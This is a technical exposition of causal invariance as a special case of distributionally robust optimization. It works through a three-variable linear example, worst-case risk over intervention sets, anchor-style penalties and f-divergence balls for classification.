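# Causal invariance as a special case of distributionally robust optimization

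## Worst-case prediction, interventions and the example used throughout

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way of choosing a predictor when the test data may follow a different distribution from the training data. Ordinary fitting minimizes the average error on the training distribution. DRO minimizes the average error on the worst distribution in some set, so the resulting predictor depends heavily on that set.

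Causal invariance comes from a separate literature, in statistics and causal inference, that looks for relations between features and a target that stay the same when the circumstances of the data change. The usual candidate is the relation between the target and its direct causes. Changed circumstances produce changed distributions, which one can collect into a set and treat like any other set in DRO. With the right set, the best worst-case predictor is the causal one, and in that sense causal invariance is a special case of DRO. Most of the practical difficulty is in finding that set.

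### Risk, worst-case risk and the ambiguity set

Let $X$ stand for the features and $Y$ for the target. A predictor $f$ turns $X$ into a guess at $Y$, and a loss function $\ell$ puts a number on how bad the guess is. Nearly everything below uses the squared error, $(Y-f(X))^2$. The expected risk of $f$ on a distribution $P$ is its average loss there:

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Y,f(X))].$$

Standard machine learning minimizes this quantity on a sample from the training distribution $P_0$. For a linear predictor and squared error, this is ordinary least squares.

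DRO replaces the single distribution with a set $\mathcal{P}$, the ambiguity set, which holds the test distributions against which one wants the predictor to be robust. The worst-case risk of $f$ is its largest expected risk on any member of the set, and DRO picks the predictor for which this is smallest:

$$\min_f\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Y,f(X))].$$

(The supremum is just the maximum, except that it also covers sets in which no single distribution attains the largest value.)

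Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must decide how much to stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf's set contained every distribution with that mean and variance. Such sets are large, because very different distributions can share the same few moments, and they include implausible distributions that ample data would rule out. From about 2013, researchers therefore turned to sets containing only the distributions within a chosen radius of a reference distribution, usually that of the observed data. Shrinking the radius to zero leaves only the reference.

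If the set contains only the training distribution, the problem reduces to least squares, as Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Anchor regression*. No predictor offers any protection if the set contains every conceivable distribution. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, start by observing that generalization is impossible when the test distribution may be arbitrary. The useful sets lie between these extremes, and there are roughly three ways to define them.

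One can define the set as a ball around the training distribution, $\{P: D(P,P_0)\le\rho\}$, where $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are and $\rho$ is the radius. An f-divergence ball contains distributions obtained by reweighting the training data, and a Wasserstein ball contains those obtained by moving data points a limited distance on average. A ball is attractive because it requires no knowledge of how the data arose, but *Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) criticizes it for ignoring such knowledge. If the real shifts all run in one direction, a ball wide enough to include them also includes many unlikely shifts in other directions, and guarding against all of them makes the predictor less accurate.

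A second way uses environments, which are sources of data that each have their own distribution. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives the example of a predictor that is trained on data from ten countries and has to work in all other countries too. The ambiguity set is then an enlargement of the set of distributions observed in the ten countries. The enlargement can be chosen without reference to causes. For example, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, take two environments and compare their second moments (the averages of products of pairs of variables). Their set contains every distribution whose second moments stay below the average for the two environments plus $\gamma$ times a measure of their difference. They assume little beyond finite second moments, and they get a causal interpretation only by adding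 invariance conditions.

The third way is to write down how the data come about and list which parts of that process may change.

### Mechanisms, interventions and invariance

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable:

$$V_i \leftarrow f_i(\text{direct causes of } V_i,\ \text{noise}_i).$$

The arrow marks an assignment. The variables on the right produce the one on the left, so rearranging the equation as one would in algebra destroys its meaning. The direct causes of a variable are the variables that appear in its own equation, and its mechanism is that equation together with its noise. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph. (Usage of the term varies a little. *Causal Inference* (2025) notes that some authors build independence of the noises into the definition and others do not. It matters, because dependent noises are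 how a hidden common cause shows up in such a model.)

An intervention changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the others as they were. The standard intervention fixes a variable at a constant. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prefer shift interventions, which add some amount to a variable and let the change propagate through the downstream equations, because shifts can vary in size while fixing a variable is all or nothing. Both kinds rely on the assumption that the other mechanisms stay the same. Intervening on a single variable can move the joint distribution very far by any ordinary measure of distance, but only in ways the unchanged equations permit, a restriction that a ball of distributions does not impose.

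Environments, such as two hospitals or two experimental conditions, also differ by interventions, which are often unknown. These differences can make predictions less accurate. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained an image classifier on pictures from wildlife cameras at ten locations and tested it at those locations and at nine new ones. The species were largely the same, but the backgrounds differed. The error rate was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones.

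A relation between features and target is invariant if it is the same in every environment. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) calls a subset $X_S$ of the features invariant between two distributions if the conditional distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$ is the same under both. A feature is unstable if its relation to the target changes between environments. Grass is an example, since image classifiers that recognize a cow on a pasture may miss a cow on a beach, as Beery and colleagues illustrated. Large vision-language models may still rely on the background in this way, according to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026).

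The distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes is the same in every environment if the mechanism of $Y$ is the same in every environment and the noise in $Y$ is independent of those causes. This is because the conditional distribution depends only on the equation for $Y$ and the distribution of its noise, and neither changes. Bühlmann calls the proof trivial and credits the insight to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. The causal predictor, which uses only the direct causes of the target, with their causal effects, relies on this invariance.

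Features other than direct causes can also be invariant. Kostin and colleagues consider predicting skin cancer from its causes and symptoms when the patient population changes. If the mechanism behind one of the symptoms is the same in both populations, then the causes plus that symptom also form an invariant set, which may predict better than the causes alone. Invariance is therefore always relative to a list of environments, and adding environments to the list can make a safe feature unsafe. Christiansen and colleagues note that if a hidden common cause drives both the features and the target $Y$, an intervention on the features can change the distribution of $Y$ given the features even though the mechanism of $Y$ is untouched.

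### The running example

One small example, solvable by hand, will serve for the rest. It has two features, a cause and an effect of the target:

$$X_1\leftarrow N_1,\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+N_2.$$

$X_1$ is standard normal, and all the noises are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. For example, $X_1$ could be a patient's exposure to a hazard, $Y$ the severity of the resulting disease, and $X_2$ a laboratory reading that responds to severity. The chain comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), where the noise of $Y$ also varies between environments, but here that noise stays fixed.

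At test time an intervention hits the mechanism of $X_2$. A shift $v$, independent of everything else, enters its equation:

$$X_2\leftarrow Y+N_2+v,\qquad \mathbb{E}[v^2]=m.$$

In the hospital example, another laboratory's machine is calibrated differently or is noisier. The number $m$ is the shift strength, and $m=0$ corresponds to the training distribution.

Take any linear predictor $b_1X_1+b_2X_2$. Since $X_2=X_1+N_Y+N_2+v$, its error is

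$$Y-b_1X_1-b_2X_2=(1-b_1-b_2)X_1+(1-b_2)N_Y-b_2(N_2+v).$$

To get the risk, square this and take the expectation. The four random quantities are independent and at most one of them, $v$, has a nonzero mean, so all the cross terms vanish. What remains is

$$R_m(b_1,b_2)=(1-b_1-b_2)^2+(1-b_2)^2+b_2^2(1+m).$$

The first term is the error from handling $X_1$ incorrectly. The second is the part of $Y$'s own noise, $N_Y$, that the predictor fails to capture, and the third is the noise added by using $X_2$. $X_2$ is still useful because it is the only feature that carries information about $N_Y$, so a predictor that ignores it captures none of that noise.

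Least squares minimizes the risk at $m=0$. Whatever $b_2$ is, setting $b_1=1-b_2$ removes the first term, which leaves $(1-b_2)^2+b_2^2$, and that is smallest at $b_2=1/2$. The least-squares predictor is therefore $(1/2,1/2)$, the plain average of the two features. Putting it back into the formula gives its risk under a shift:

$$R_m(1/2,1/2)=\frac14+\frac{1+m}{4}=\frac{2+m}{4}.$$

The causal predictor uses only $X_1$, with its true effect of 1, so its coefficients are $(1,0)$. The first and third terms of its risk are zero and the second is 1, so its risk is 1 at every $m$.

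The two risks are equal when $(2+m)/4=1$, that is, at $m=2$. Least squares has the smaller risk for $m<2$, and the causal predictor does for $m>2$. For comparison, the table also includes the best predictor in training that uses only $X_2$ and the predictor that always guesses zero.

| Predictor $(b_1,b_2)$ | $m=0$ | $m=1$ | $m=2$ | $m=4$ | $m=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (1/2, 1/2) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
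| Causal (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only $X_2$ (0, 2/3) | 0.67 | 1.11 | 1.56 | 2.44 | 5.11 |
| Always zero (0, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The last row shows that a flat risk does not by itself make a predictor good. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point about their version of the chain, where the regression on no features is invariant but predicts poorly.

A shift of strength $m=2$ is not extreme. In training, $X_2$ has variance 3, so its standard deviation is about 1.73. A constant offset of about 1.41 in every reading, which is less than one standard deviation, gives $m=2$. Extra random noise of variance 2 gives the same strength, because the formula depends on $v$ only through its mean square.

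Refitting the regression after the shift also shows the instability of $X_2$. The best slope for predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ alone, without an intercept, is $2/(3+m)$, which falls from 2/3 in training to 2/5 at $m=2$. The slope on $X_1$ alone is 1 whatever happens to $X_2$. A larger training sample would not fix the problem, because the least-squares coefficients are already optimal for the training distribution.

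Suppose the ambiguity set contains every shift with $m\le M$. Risk never falls as $m$ grows, so each predictor has its worst case at $m=M$. Least squares has a smaller worst-case risk than the causal predictor if $M<2$ and a larger one if $M>2$, but we have not yet ruled out a third linear predictor that beats both. If $m$ is unbounded, every predictor with $b_2\ne0$ has infinite worst-case risk, and $(1,0)$ has the smallest worst-case risk among the others. A general theorem on causal predictors extends this pattern to other models.

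### Choosing the set, its size and a way to check it

So far the shift has acted on $X_2$. Suppose instead that it acts on the target, so that $Y\leftarrow X_1+N_Y+w$ with $\mathbb{E}[w^2]=q$, and the equation for $X_2$ returns to its training form. The same calculation gives the causal predictor a risk of $1+q$ and least squares a risk of $(2+q)/4$. Least squares is now better at every strength, and by a growing margin, because $X_2$ responds to the shift in $Y$ and $X_1$ does not. Rothenhäusler and colleagues found something similar when the shifts acted on a hidden common cause: the true causal effect predicted worse than ordinary regression at every strength they examined. Which of the two predictors is more robust therefore depends on the set of shifts considered.

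The size of the intervention set matters as well as the kind of interventions in it. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if a predictor minimizes worst-case risk over a chosen set of interventions on the features, its worst-case risk on any subset is no higher than the causal predictor's. It can do worse than the causal predictor if the real interventions fall outside the chosen set. Choosing too large a set can also raise the risk unnecessarily, as in the example, where the risk is 1 although 0.5 was achievable. This happens in practice too. Kostin and colleagues observe that plain training-set fitting often outperforms invariance methods on realistic benchmarks, partly because invariant features alone can predict a particular target population only weakly.

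*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) calls for an ambiguity set that is diverse enough to reach beyond the training data, realistic, and still tractable to optimize over. The first two requirements are in tension, and no formula can balance them without some knowledge of where the data will come from. Anyone who wants a robust predictor has to choose the ambiguity set, decide its size and check it. For the laboratory reading, that means deciding whether only the machine can change or the disease as well, choosing a value for $M$, and then checking whether the shifts at hospitals not used in the fitting stay inside the set.

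## Write down the interventions and find the best worst-case predictor

In the running example, least squares and the causal predictor have the same risk at shift strength 2, but a third predictor might do better than both. Once we list the interventions in the ambiguity set, we can find out using only algebra. The problem is easiest to solve for the largest set, which contains every intervention of any size on any variables except the target.

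### The theorem for unlimited interventions

Suppose the target follows a linear equation $Y\leftarrow\beta^\top X+N_Y$, where $N_Y$ has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and the vector $\beta$ has a zero for every feature that is not a direct cause of $Y$. The features may include effects of $Y$. Let $\mathcal{P}$ contain every distribution that interventions on the features can produce. Then

$$\arg\min_b\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_P[(Y-b^\top X)^2]=\beta.$$

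The best worst-case linear predictor is the vector of causal coefficients. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give the result in this form and credit it to *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015). The proof has two steps.

The causal predictor has risk $\sigma^2$ everywhere in the set, because its error is $Y-\beta^\top X=N_Y$ and no intervention on the features changes the equation for $Y$ or the distribution of $N_Y$.

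Any other predictor's risk can grow without limit. Take some $b\neq\beta$ and the intervention that sets all the features to fixed numbers $a$. This cuts every arrow into the features, including any that come from $Y$, so the features no longer carry information about $N_Y$. The error is now $(\beta-b)^\top a+N_Y$, and the risk is

$$\sigma^2+\big((\beta-b)^\top a\big)^2.$$

With $a=t(\beta-b)$ the second term is $t^2\lVert\beta-b\rVert^4$, which goes to infinity with $t$. Every linear predictor except $\beta$ therefore has infinite worst-case risk.

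In the running example, least squares has a risk of $1+(a_1-a_2)^2/4$ when we set $X_1=a_1$ and $X_2=a_2$. If someone types a laboratory reading of 4 into the record of a patient with exposure 0, the risk is 5. The causal predictor does not use the reading, so its risk stays at 1.

The argument also applies to nonlinear predictors. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, prove that if a predictor $f$ differs from the causal function at any point $a$, then setting the features to $a$ gives $f$ an excess risk equal to the squared difference at $a$. So the causal function is still the only optimum, but here another predictor's worst-case risk may be only slightly higher.

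Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove their theorem for a different ambiguity set. Up to a technical condition on densities, it contains every distribution in which the conditional distribution of $Y$ given a subset $X_S$ of the features is the same as in training. To prove the theorem, they take any distribution in the set, keep the joint distribution of $X_S$ and $Y$, and redraw the other features independently. The new distribution is still in the set, and the other features no longer help predict $Y$, so no predictor does better under it than the conditional mean of $Y$ given $X_S$. The direct causes of $Y$ are a valid choice of $S$ as long as no intervention acts on $Y$.

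This version proves that the conditional mean is an optimum, but not that it is the only one. Its set of distributions also depends on the chosen subset, as Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) point out in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*. In the running example with normal noise, taking $S=\{X_1\}$ makes $(1,0)$ optimal and taking $S=\{X_1,X_2\}$ makes least squares optimal, each for its own ambiguity set. Choosing between these predictors requires knowing which mechanisms can change, and training data cannot supply all of that knowledge. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that one can test invariance across the training environments but must assume it in the test environment, and they doubt that anyone can prove much about new environments without a similar assumption.

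### What goes wrong when a condition fails

If the mechanism of $Y$ can change, the first step of the proof fails. The previous section showed least squares beating the causal predictor when a shift of strength $q$ enters the equation for $Y$. Solving for the best predictor gives a more extreme result. The risk is

$$(1-b_1-b_2)^2+(1-b_2)^2(1+q)+b_2^2,$$

which is smallest at $b_2=(1+q)/(2+q)$ and $b_1=1-b_2$. As $q$ grows, the optimum tends to $(0,1)$, the predictor that repeats the laboratory reading and ignores the cause. This makes sense, because if the disease becomes more severe for reasons unrelated to exposure, only the reading responds. Unlimited interventions on the wrong variable thus lead to the exact opposite of the causal predictor.

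Sometimes the data reveal this failure. Bühlmann describes invariant causal prediction, which tests every subset of features for invariance across environments and keeps the features common to all the subsets that pass. If the environments act directly on $Y$, then under a standard technical assumption every subset fails the test given enough data, and the procedure returns no causes.

The causal function can have constant risk even when the features and $Y$ have hidden common causes, provided that no intervention affects those causes. Christiansen and colleagues use the model $Y\leftarrow f(X)+\xi$, where $\xi$ may depend on a hidden variable that also affects the features. Interventions on $X$ don't change $\xi$, so the risk of the causal function $f$ is always $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]$. However, $f$ is no longer the conditional mean of $Y$ given its causes, because the hidden variable distorts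 that mean. The model also covers effects of $Y$ if we relabel the variables. In the running example, we can call $N_Y$ the hidden variable and treat $X_2$ as a feature that depends on it.

Interventions on the hidden variable are another matter. Here is a model from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, without its environment variable and with all noises of variance 1:

$$H\leftarrow N_H,\qquad X\leftarrow H+N_X,\qquad Y\leftarrow X+2H+N_Y.$$

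The causal effect of $X$ is 1, but the least-squares slope is 2 because $X$ is also a proxy for $H$. In training, least squares has risk 3 and the causal predictor has risk 5. A shift of strength $m$ in $X$ changes these risks to $3+m$ and 5, so the causal predictor has lower risk once $m$ exceeds 2. The same shift in $H$ changes them to $3+m$ and $5+4m$, so least squares has lower risk at every strength. If shifts in $H$ are unbounded, the only slope with finite worst-case risk is 3, which is further from the causal effect than the least-squares slope is.

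The causal function is among the optima if at least one intervention in the set makes the features independent of the hidden variables. Christiansen and colleagues call such an intervention confounding-removing. Under it, a predictor's risk is $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]$ plus its mean squared distance from the causal function, so every predictor has a risk of at least $\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]$, and the causal function's risk never exceeds this value under any distribution in the set. But being among the optima is a rather weak recommendation. Suppose the set for the running example holds just two distributions, the training distribution and the one in which both features have been set to 0. Least squares has risks of 0.5 and 1, respectively, and the causal predictor has a risk of 1 on both. They tie in the worst case, but least squares is preferable because its risk is lower on the training distribution.

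If the interventions produce unlimited variation in every direction of the feature space, as unlimited shifts of all the features do, then the causal predictor is the only optimum among linear predictors. Let $u$ be the root mean square difference between the predictions of $b$ and $\beta$ under some intervention, and let $\sigma^2=\mathbb{E}[\xi^2]$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the risk of $b$ is at least $(u-\sigma)^2$. Under unlimited variation, $u$ has no upper bound for any $b\neq\beta$, so the worst-case risk of $b$ is infinite. The same inequality shows that if a predictor does at least as well as the causal one, with worst-case risk at most $\sigma^2$, then $u\le2\sigma$, so its mean squared distance from the causal function is at most $4\sigma^2$ under every intervention in the set. Christiansen and colleagues prove this bound for nonlinear functions too.

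Interventions can also be drastic without acting directly on the feature that predicts $Y$. Kühne and colleagues construct a case where $Y$ is a fair coin with no causes, and a feature $X_1$ records the result. A switch $X_2$ determines whether this record is exact or wrong with probability $p<1/2$. Interventions may change the switch in any way, even making it depend on the coin, but they cannot act on $X_1$ directly. Because $Y$ has no direct causes, the causal predictor always predicts one half and has a squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses $X_1$ has a squared error of at most $p(1-p)$ under every intervention, or 0.09 if $p=0.1$.

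A less important condition is that the noise in $Y$ is additive and has a fixed variance. Kühne and colleagues note that if the variance of $Y$ depends on its causes, interventions can raise the causal predictor's risk, for example by moving patients into a range of exposures where the disease is less predictable. The causal function's risk is then no longer constant across interventions, but the function is still a worst-case optimum if the interventions can set all the features, since no predictor can remove that variance.

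The best predictor described so far depends on knowing the model, which the training data may not determine. Christiansen and colleagues give a family of models that have the same training distribution but differ in the scale of a hidden variable. If an intervention sets $X$ to a multiple of that variable, the models imply different test distributions, and any slope except the causal one can have arbitrarily large error under one of them. Even when the training data determine the causal function, they do so only within the observed range of the features. Interventions that push the features outside that range require a further assumption about the function, such as linearity.

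### Bounded interventions and the charge of excessive caution

Rothenhäusler and colleagues object that real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large, and that protecting against shifts of any size makes a predictor less accurate on ordinary and moderately shifted data. The objection is fair, and the remedy is to bound the interventions and solve the worst-case problem again.

In the running example, let the set contain every shift of $X_2$ with strength $m\le M$. The worst case is at $M$, so the task is to minimize

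$$R_M(b_1,b_2)=(1-b_1-b_2)^2+(1-b_2)^2+(1+M)b_2^2.$$

Choosing $b_1=1-b_2$ removes the first term. Setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives $1-b_2=(1+M)b_2$, and therefore

$$b_2=\frac{1}{2+M},\qquad b_1=\frac{1+M}{2+M},\qquad \text{worst-case risk}=\frac{1+M}{2+M}.$$

At $M=2$, least squares and the causal predictor both have a worst-case risk of 1, while the best predictor, $(3/4,1/4)$, has a worst-case risk of 0.75. For every finite $M$ above 0, the best predictor is a third one with a lower worst-case risk than either.

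| Bound $M$ | Best predictor | Its worst-case risk | Its risk if no shift occurs | Worst case, least squares | Worst case, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | (0.83, 0.17) | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | (0.92, 0.08) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
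| No limit | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | Infinite | 1.00 |

The causal predictor appears only in the last row, as the limit for large $M$. *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (2020) describes the same arrangement for a wider class of linear models, with least squares and the causal coefficients at the two ends of a spectrum of estimators, each optimal for some class of distributions. If the noises in the example are normal, allowing nonlinear predictors does not help, because the set includes a normal shift of variance $M$, against which the linear predictor in the table is the best function of any kind.

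The bounded predictor still does well when the bound is somewhat wrong. At an actual strength of $m$, the predictor for $M=2$ has risk $(10+m)/16$, which is lower than that of least squares for $m>2/3$ and lower than that of the causal predictor for $m<6$. Choosing $M$ from data is a separate problem, but the risk in this example is linear in $m$, so the average risk over many hospitals equals the risk at their average shift strength. The predictor for $M=2$ is therefore also the best one on average for hospitals whose strengths average 2. The excessive caution in this example comes almost entirely from letting $M$ go to infinity, rather than from optimizing for the worst case.

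With large enough shifts, the invariant predictor can also do better on average than least squares on the pooled data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyze a model in which the coefficient linking $Y$ to one of its effects varies randomly between environments. If that coefficient averages zero, regression on the invariant features has an expected error in a new environment no larger than that of pooled least squares. If the average is not zero, the same holds once the coefficient varies enough.

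Their experiments fit this pattern. They predicted the activity of yeast genes from that of other genes, using 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 samples in which one gene had been deleted, and tested on held-out deletions. Pooled regression did well in the 39 problems where the deleted gene was a cause of the target. In 269 others, the deleted gene was strongly correlated with the target but didn't cause it, and pooled regression made more severe mistakes than regression on an estimated invariant subset. The two methods did equally well on a dataset about schools, which the researchers attributed to small differences between the environments.

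Large shifts are most plausible when people react to the predictor. Kühne and colleagues give the example of a car insurer whose premiums depend on a car's safety features and its color. Adding safety features lowers both the premium and the chance of a claim, whereas choosing a different color lowers only the premium. Once customers know the formula, little limits how many will choose a color for the lower premium, so a bound estimated from past data would be too small.

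They also ran a version of this game in a physical tunnel where sensors measure light from a controllable source. The task was to predict a yes-or-no variable computed from one sensor, while an opponent tried to lower the average prediction by choosing among up to 49 experimental settings that altered two other sensors. The opponent strongly affected only the predictor that used all the variables, and when the opponent had many settings to choose from, that predictor had the largest error of those compared. A predictor that used only the settings of the light source was safe but less accurate than one that also used two sensors the opponent could not alter. They suspect that something unmeasured, such as background light, acts on all the sensors, which would explain why the two extra readings help predict the target without being causes or effects of it. So a purely causal predictor can lose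 some accuracy by discarding other features whose relation to the target is stable, and recovering that accuracy does not require choosing $M$.

### Two senses of "special case"

The ambiguity set in DRO can be any set of distributions, including a set of interventional distributions, so causal invariance is formally a special case of DRO. This is nearly trivial, because every predictor that is optimal for some distribution solves a DRO problem whose ambiguity set contains only that distribution.

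The more substantial connection is between worst-case risk and a penalty. In the running example,

$$R_M(b_1,b_2)=R_0(b_1,b_2)+M\,b_2^2.$$

The worst-case risk is the training risk plus $M$ times $b_2^2$, where $b_2^2$ is the rate at which the risk grows with the strength of the shift. Minimizing the worst-case risk therefore means minimizing the training risk plus a penalty on sensitivity to the intervention, and the bound $M$ on the intervention is the penalty's weight. As $M$ grows, the penalty forces $b_2$ toward 0. When $b_2=0$, the error $Y-b_1X_1$ has the same distribution whatever the shift, which is an invariance condition.

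The same works in any linear structural causal model. A vector of shifts $v$ passes through the equations linearly, so the error of $b$ is its unshifted error plus $c_b^\top v$ for some vector $c_b$ that depends on $b$ and on the equations. If the shifts are independent of the noise and their second-moment matrix is at most $M\Sigma$, then

$$\text{worst-case risk}=R_0(b)+M\,c_b^\top\Sigma c_b,$$

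provided the unshifted error has mean zero. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes the directions of the shifts, and $M$ their strength. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove an identity of this kind and build their method, anchor regression, on a version of the penalty that one can estimate from training environments. Bühlmann adds the matching statement about the limit: if the error is uncorrelated with the variable that labels the environments, it has the same distribution under every shift in the directions along which the environments differ, and the converse is also true.

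In this sense, an invariance constraint is the limiting case of a DRO problem, and the finite cases are also useful. The identity depends on linear equations, squared error and shifts, and the invariant predictor it yields need not be the causal one. With shifts in both features of the running example, $c_b=(1-b_1-b_2,\,-b_2)$, and only $b=(1,0)$ makes both entries zero. With shifts in $X_2$ alone, the constraint leaves $b_1$ free, and minimizing the training risk determines its value. That value is the causal effect only because $X_1$ and $Y$ have no hidden common cause.

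Comparing the intervention penalty with ordinary regularization shows where causal knowledge enters. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recall that if the test features contain independent measurement errors of strength up to $M$, the worst-case risk is the training risk plus $M\sum_k b_k^2$, the penalty used in ridge regression. The intervention penalty has the same term for $X_2$, since nothing in the example depends on $X_2$, but a different term for $X_1$. An error in measuring exposure doesn't change the disease and adds $Mb_1^2$ to the risk, whereas a real change in exposure also changes the disease and the reading, and adds $M(1-b_1-b_2)^2$. With unlimited measurement error in both features, the best worst-case predictor always guesses zero, while with unlimited interventions on both it is the causal predictor.

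### Causality as a form of robustness

One can also read the minimax theorem in the other direction and treat causal coefficients as the solution to a worst-case problem. Meinshausen (2018), in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*, is an early source for this reading. Bing and colleagues credit him with the result that, for linear models, the causal predictor is the unique solution when the set contains interventions of arbitrary strength on all variables except $Y$. Bühlmann develops the idea for environments that neither act directly on $Y$ nor change the mechanism between $X$ and $Y$. Over the class of all such environments, the causal parameter minimizes the worst-case risk. Bühlmann hopes that minimizing a risk will spare researchers some of the difficulties of searching for a causal graph.

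This would be circular as a definition of causality, because both of his conditions are already causal statements. We have to know what it means for an environment to act on $Y$ directly before we can say which distributions belong in the set. The worst-case problem is useful in practice because it still has an answer when environments affect $Y$ or the hidden variables. Data of this kind generally cannot identify the causal coefficients, but there is still a predictor with the smallest worst-case risk over large shifts in the directions observed. Bühlmann calls the variables this predictor uses causal in a "diluted" sense, meaning that they help to explain $Y$ in a stable way across many perturbations, whether or not they are direct causes of $Y$.

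Finding the best worst-case predictor also does not always identify the causal variables. Bing and colleagues consider a predictor that receives only some unknown transformation of these variables, as when a camera records pixels instead of objects. Unlimited interventions on the causal variables still determine the best worst-case predictor uniquely on the inputs that can occur. They do not determine the variables themselves, because any invertible recoding of them, with a matching change in the function applied to them, gives the same predictions and the same worst-case risk. This does not matter if the goal is only robust prediction, but recovering the causes from a robust predictor requires further assumptions.

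## What an f-divergence ball protects against

Building an ambiguity set from interventions requires knowing which mechanisms can change. An f-divergence ball needs only the training distribution and a radius, so it is the natural choice without that knowledge. In the running example, though, minimizing the worst-case risk over the ball gives least squares at every radius, so enlarging the ball never moves the solution toward the causal predictor.

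### Reweighting the training distribution

Let $r(x,y)$ be the ratio of the test density to the training density at a point, that is, the weight the point has at test time relative to training. An f-divergence is the training average of a convex function of this ratio,

$$D_\varphi(P\,\|\,P_0)=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\varphi(r(X,Y))],\qquad \varphi(1)=0,$$

where $\varphi$ is the "f" of the name. The expected loss under $P$ equals $\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[r\,\ell]$, so the worst-case risk over a ball of radius $\rho$ is

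$$\sup_{r\ge0}\ \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[r(X,Y)\,\ell(Y,f(X))]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[r]=1,\ \ \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\varphi(r)]\le\rho.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence has $\varphi(t)=t\ln t$, and the chi-square divergence has $\varphi(t)=(t-1)^2$ (some authors halve it). Conditional value at risk (CVaR) comes from a function $\varphi$ that is 0 up to $1/\alpha$ and infinite beyond, so no point can count for more than $1/\alpha$ times its training weight. We can think of the weights as chosen by an adversary who has seen the predictor. Under CVaR, the adversary puts all the weight on the fraction $\alpha$ of the data with the highest losses, and the worst-case risk is the average loss on that fraction.

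The other balls also concentrate on high losses. For the chi-square ball, Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use a dual formula that in the present notation reads

$$\inf_\eta\Big\{\sqrt{1+\rho}\ \big(\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]\big)^{1/2}+\eta\Big\}.$$

Losses below the threshold $\eta$ drop out, and losses above it count by the square of their excess.

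Reweighting cannot create a combination of features that never occurs in training, such as a cow on a beach when no training image shows one. The proof for unlimited interventions set the features to fixed numbers. This puts all the probability on an event that has probability zero in the running example, so those interventions lie outside every f-divergence ball, whatever its radius. A milder intervention can also have infinite divergence for some choices of $\varphi$. If the laboratory's machine adds normal noise of variance 1 or more to the readings, the chi-square divergence from the training distribution is infinite, because the density ratio grows too fast in the tails. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is finite whatever the variance of the noise, so whether a ball can contain a given intervention depends on $\varphi$ as well as on the radius.

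### Classification: the ordinary classifier again

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that the ball changes very little for classifiers. Their first theorem concerns the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a misclassified point and 0 otherwise. If one classifier has a lower error rate than another on the training distribution, it also has a lower worst-case error over the ball, as long as its worst-case error is below 1. Minimizing the training error and minimizing the worst-case error then select the same classifiers.

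The chi-square ball shows why. With only two possible losses, the adversary can do no better than give all misclassified points one weight and all correctly classified points another. If the error rate is $e$, solving for the two weights gives

$$\text{worst-case error}=e+\sqrt{\rho\,e(1-e)},$$

until this reaches 1. At $\rho=0.5$, an error rate of 5% becomes 20.4% and an error rate of 10% becomes 31.2%. The formula is increasing in $e$ and contains nothing else about the classifier. It does not matter which points the classifier gets wrong, or whether its mistakes all fall on one kind of patient. For CVaR, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, derive an even simpler formula, $\min\{1,e/\alpha\}$.

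This argument does not apply directly to the smooth surrogates people train with in practice, such as the logistic loss, because they take many values. Hu and colleagues' second theorem covers the standard surrogates, assuming unlimited data and an unrestricted choice of function. It shows that the robust solution also predicts the most likely label under the training distribution at every point where the worst-case distribution puts weight. The proof is by contradiction. If the robust solution preferred a less likely label at some point, the worst-case distribution would have to give that label more weight than the likelier one. Moving some of that weight to the likelier label would then raise the loss without raising the divergence, so the distribution could not have been the worst case.

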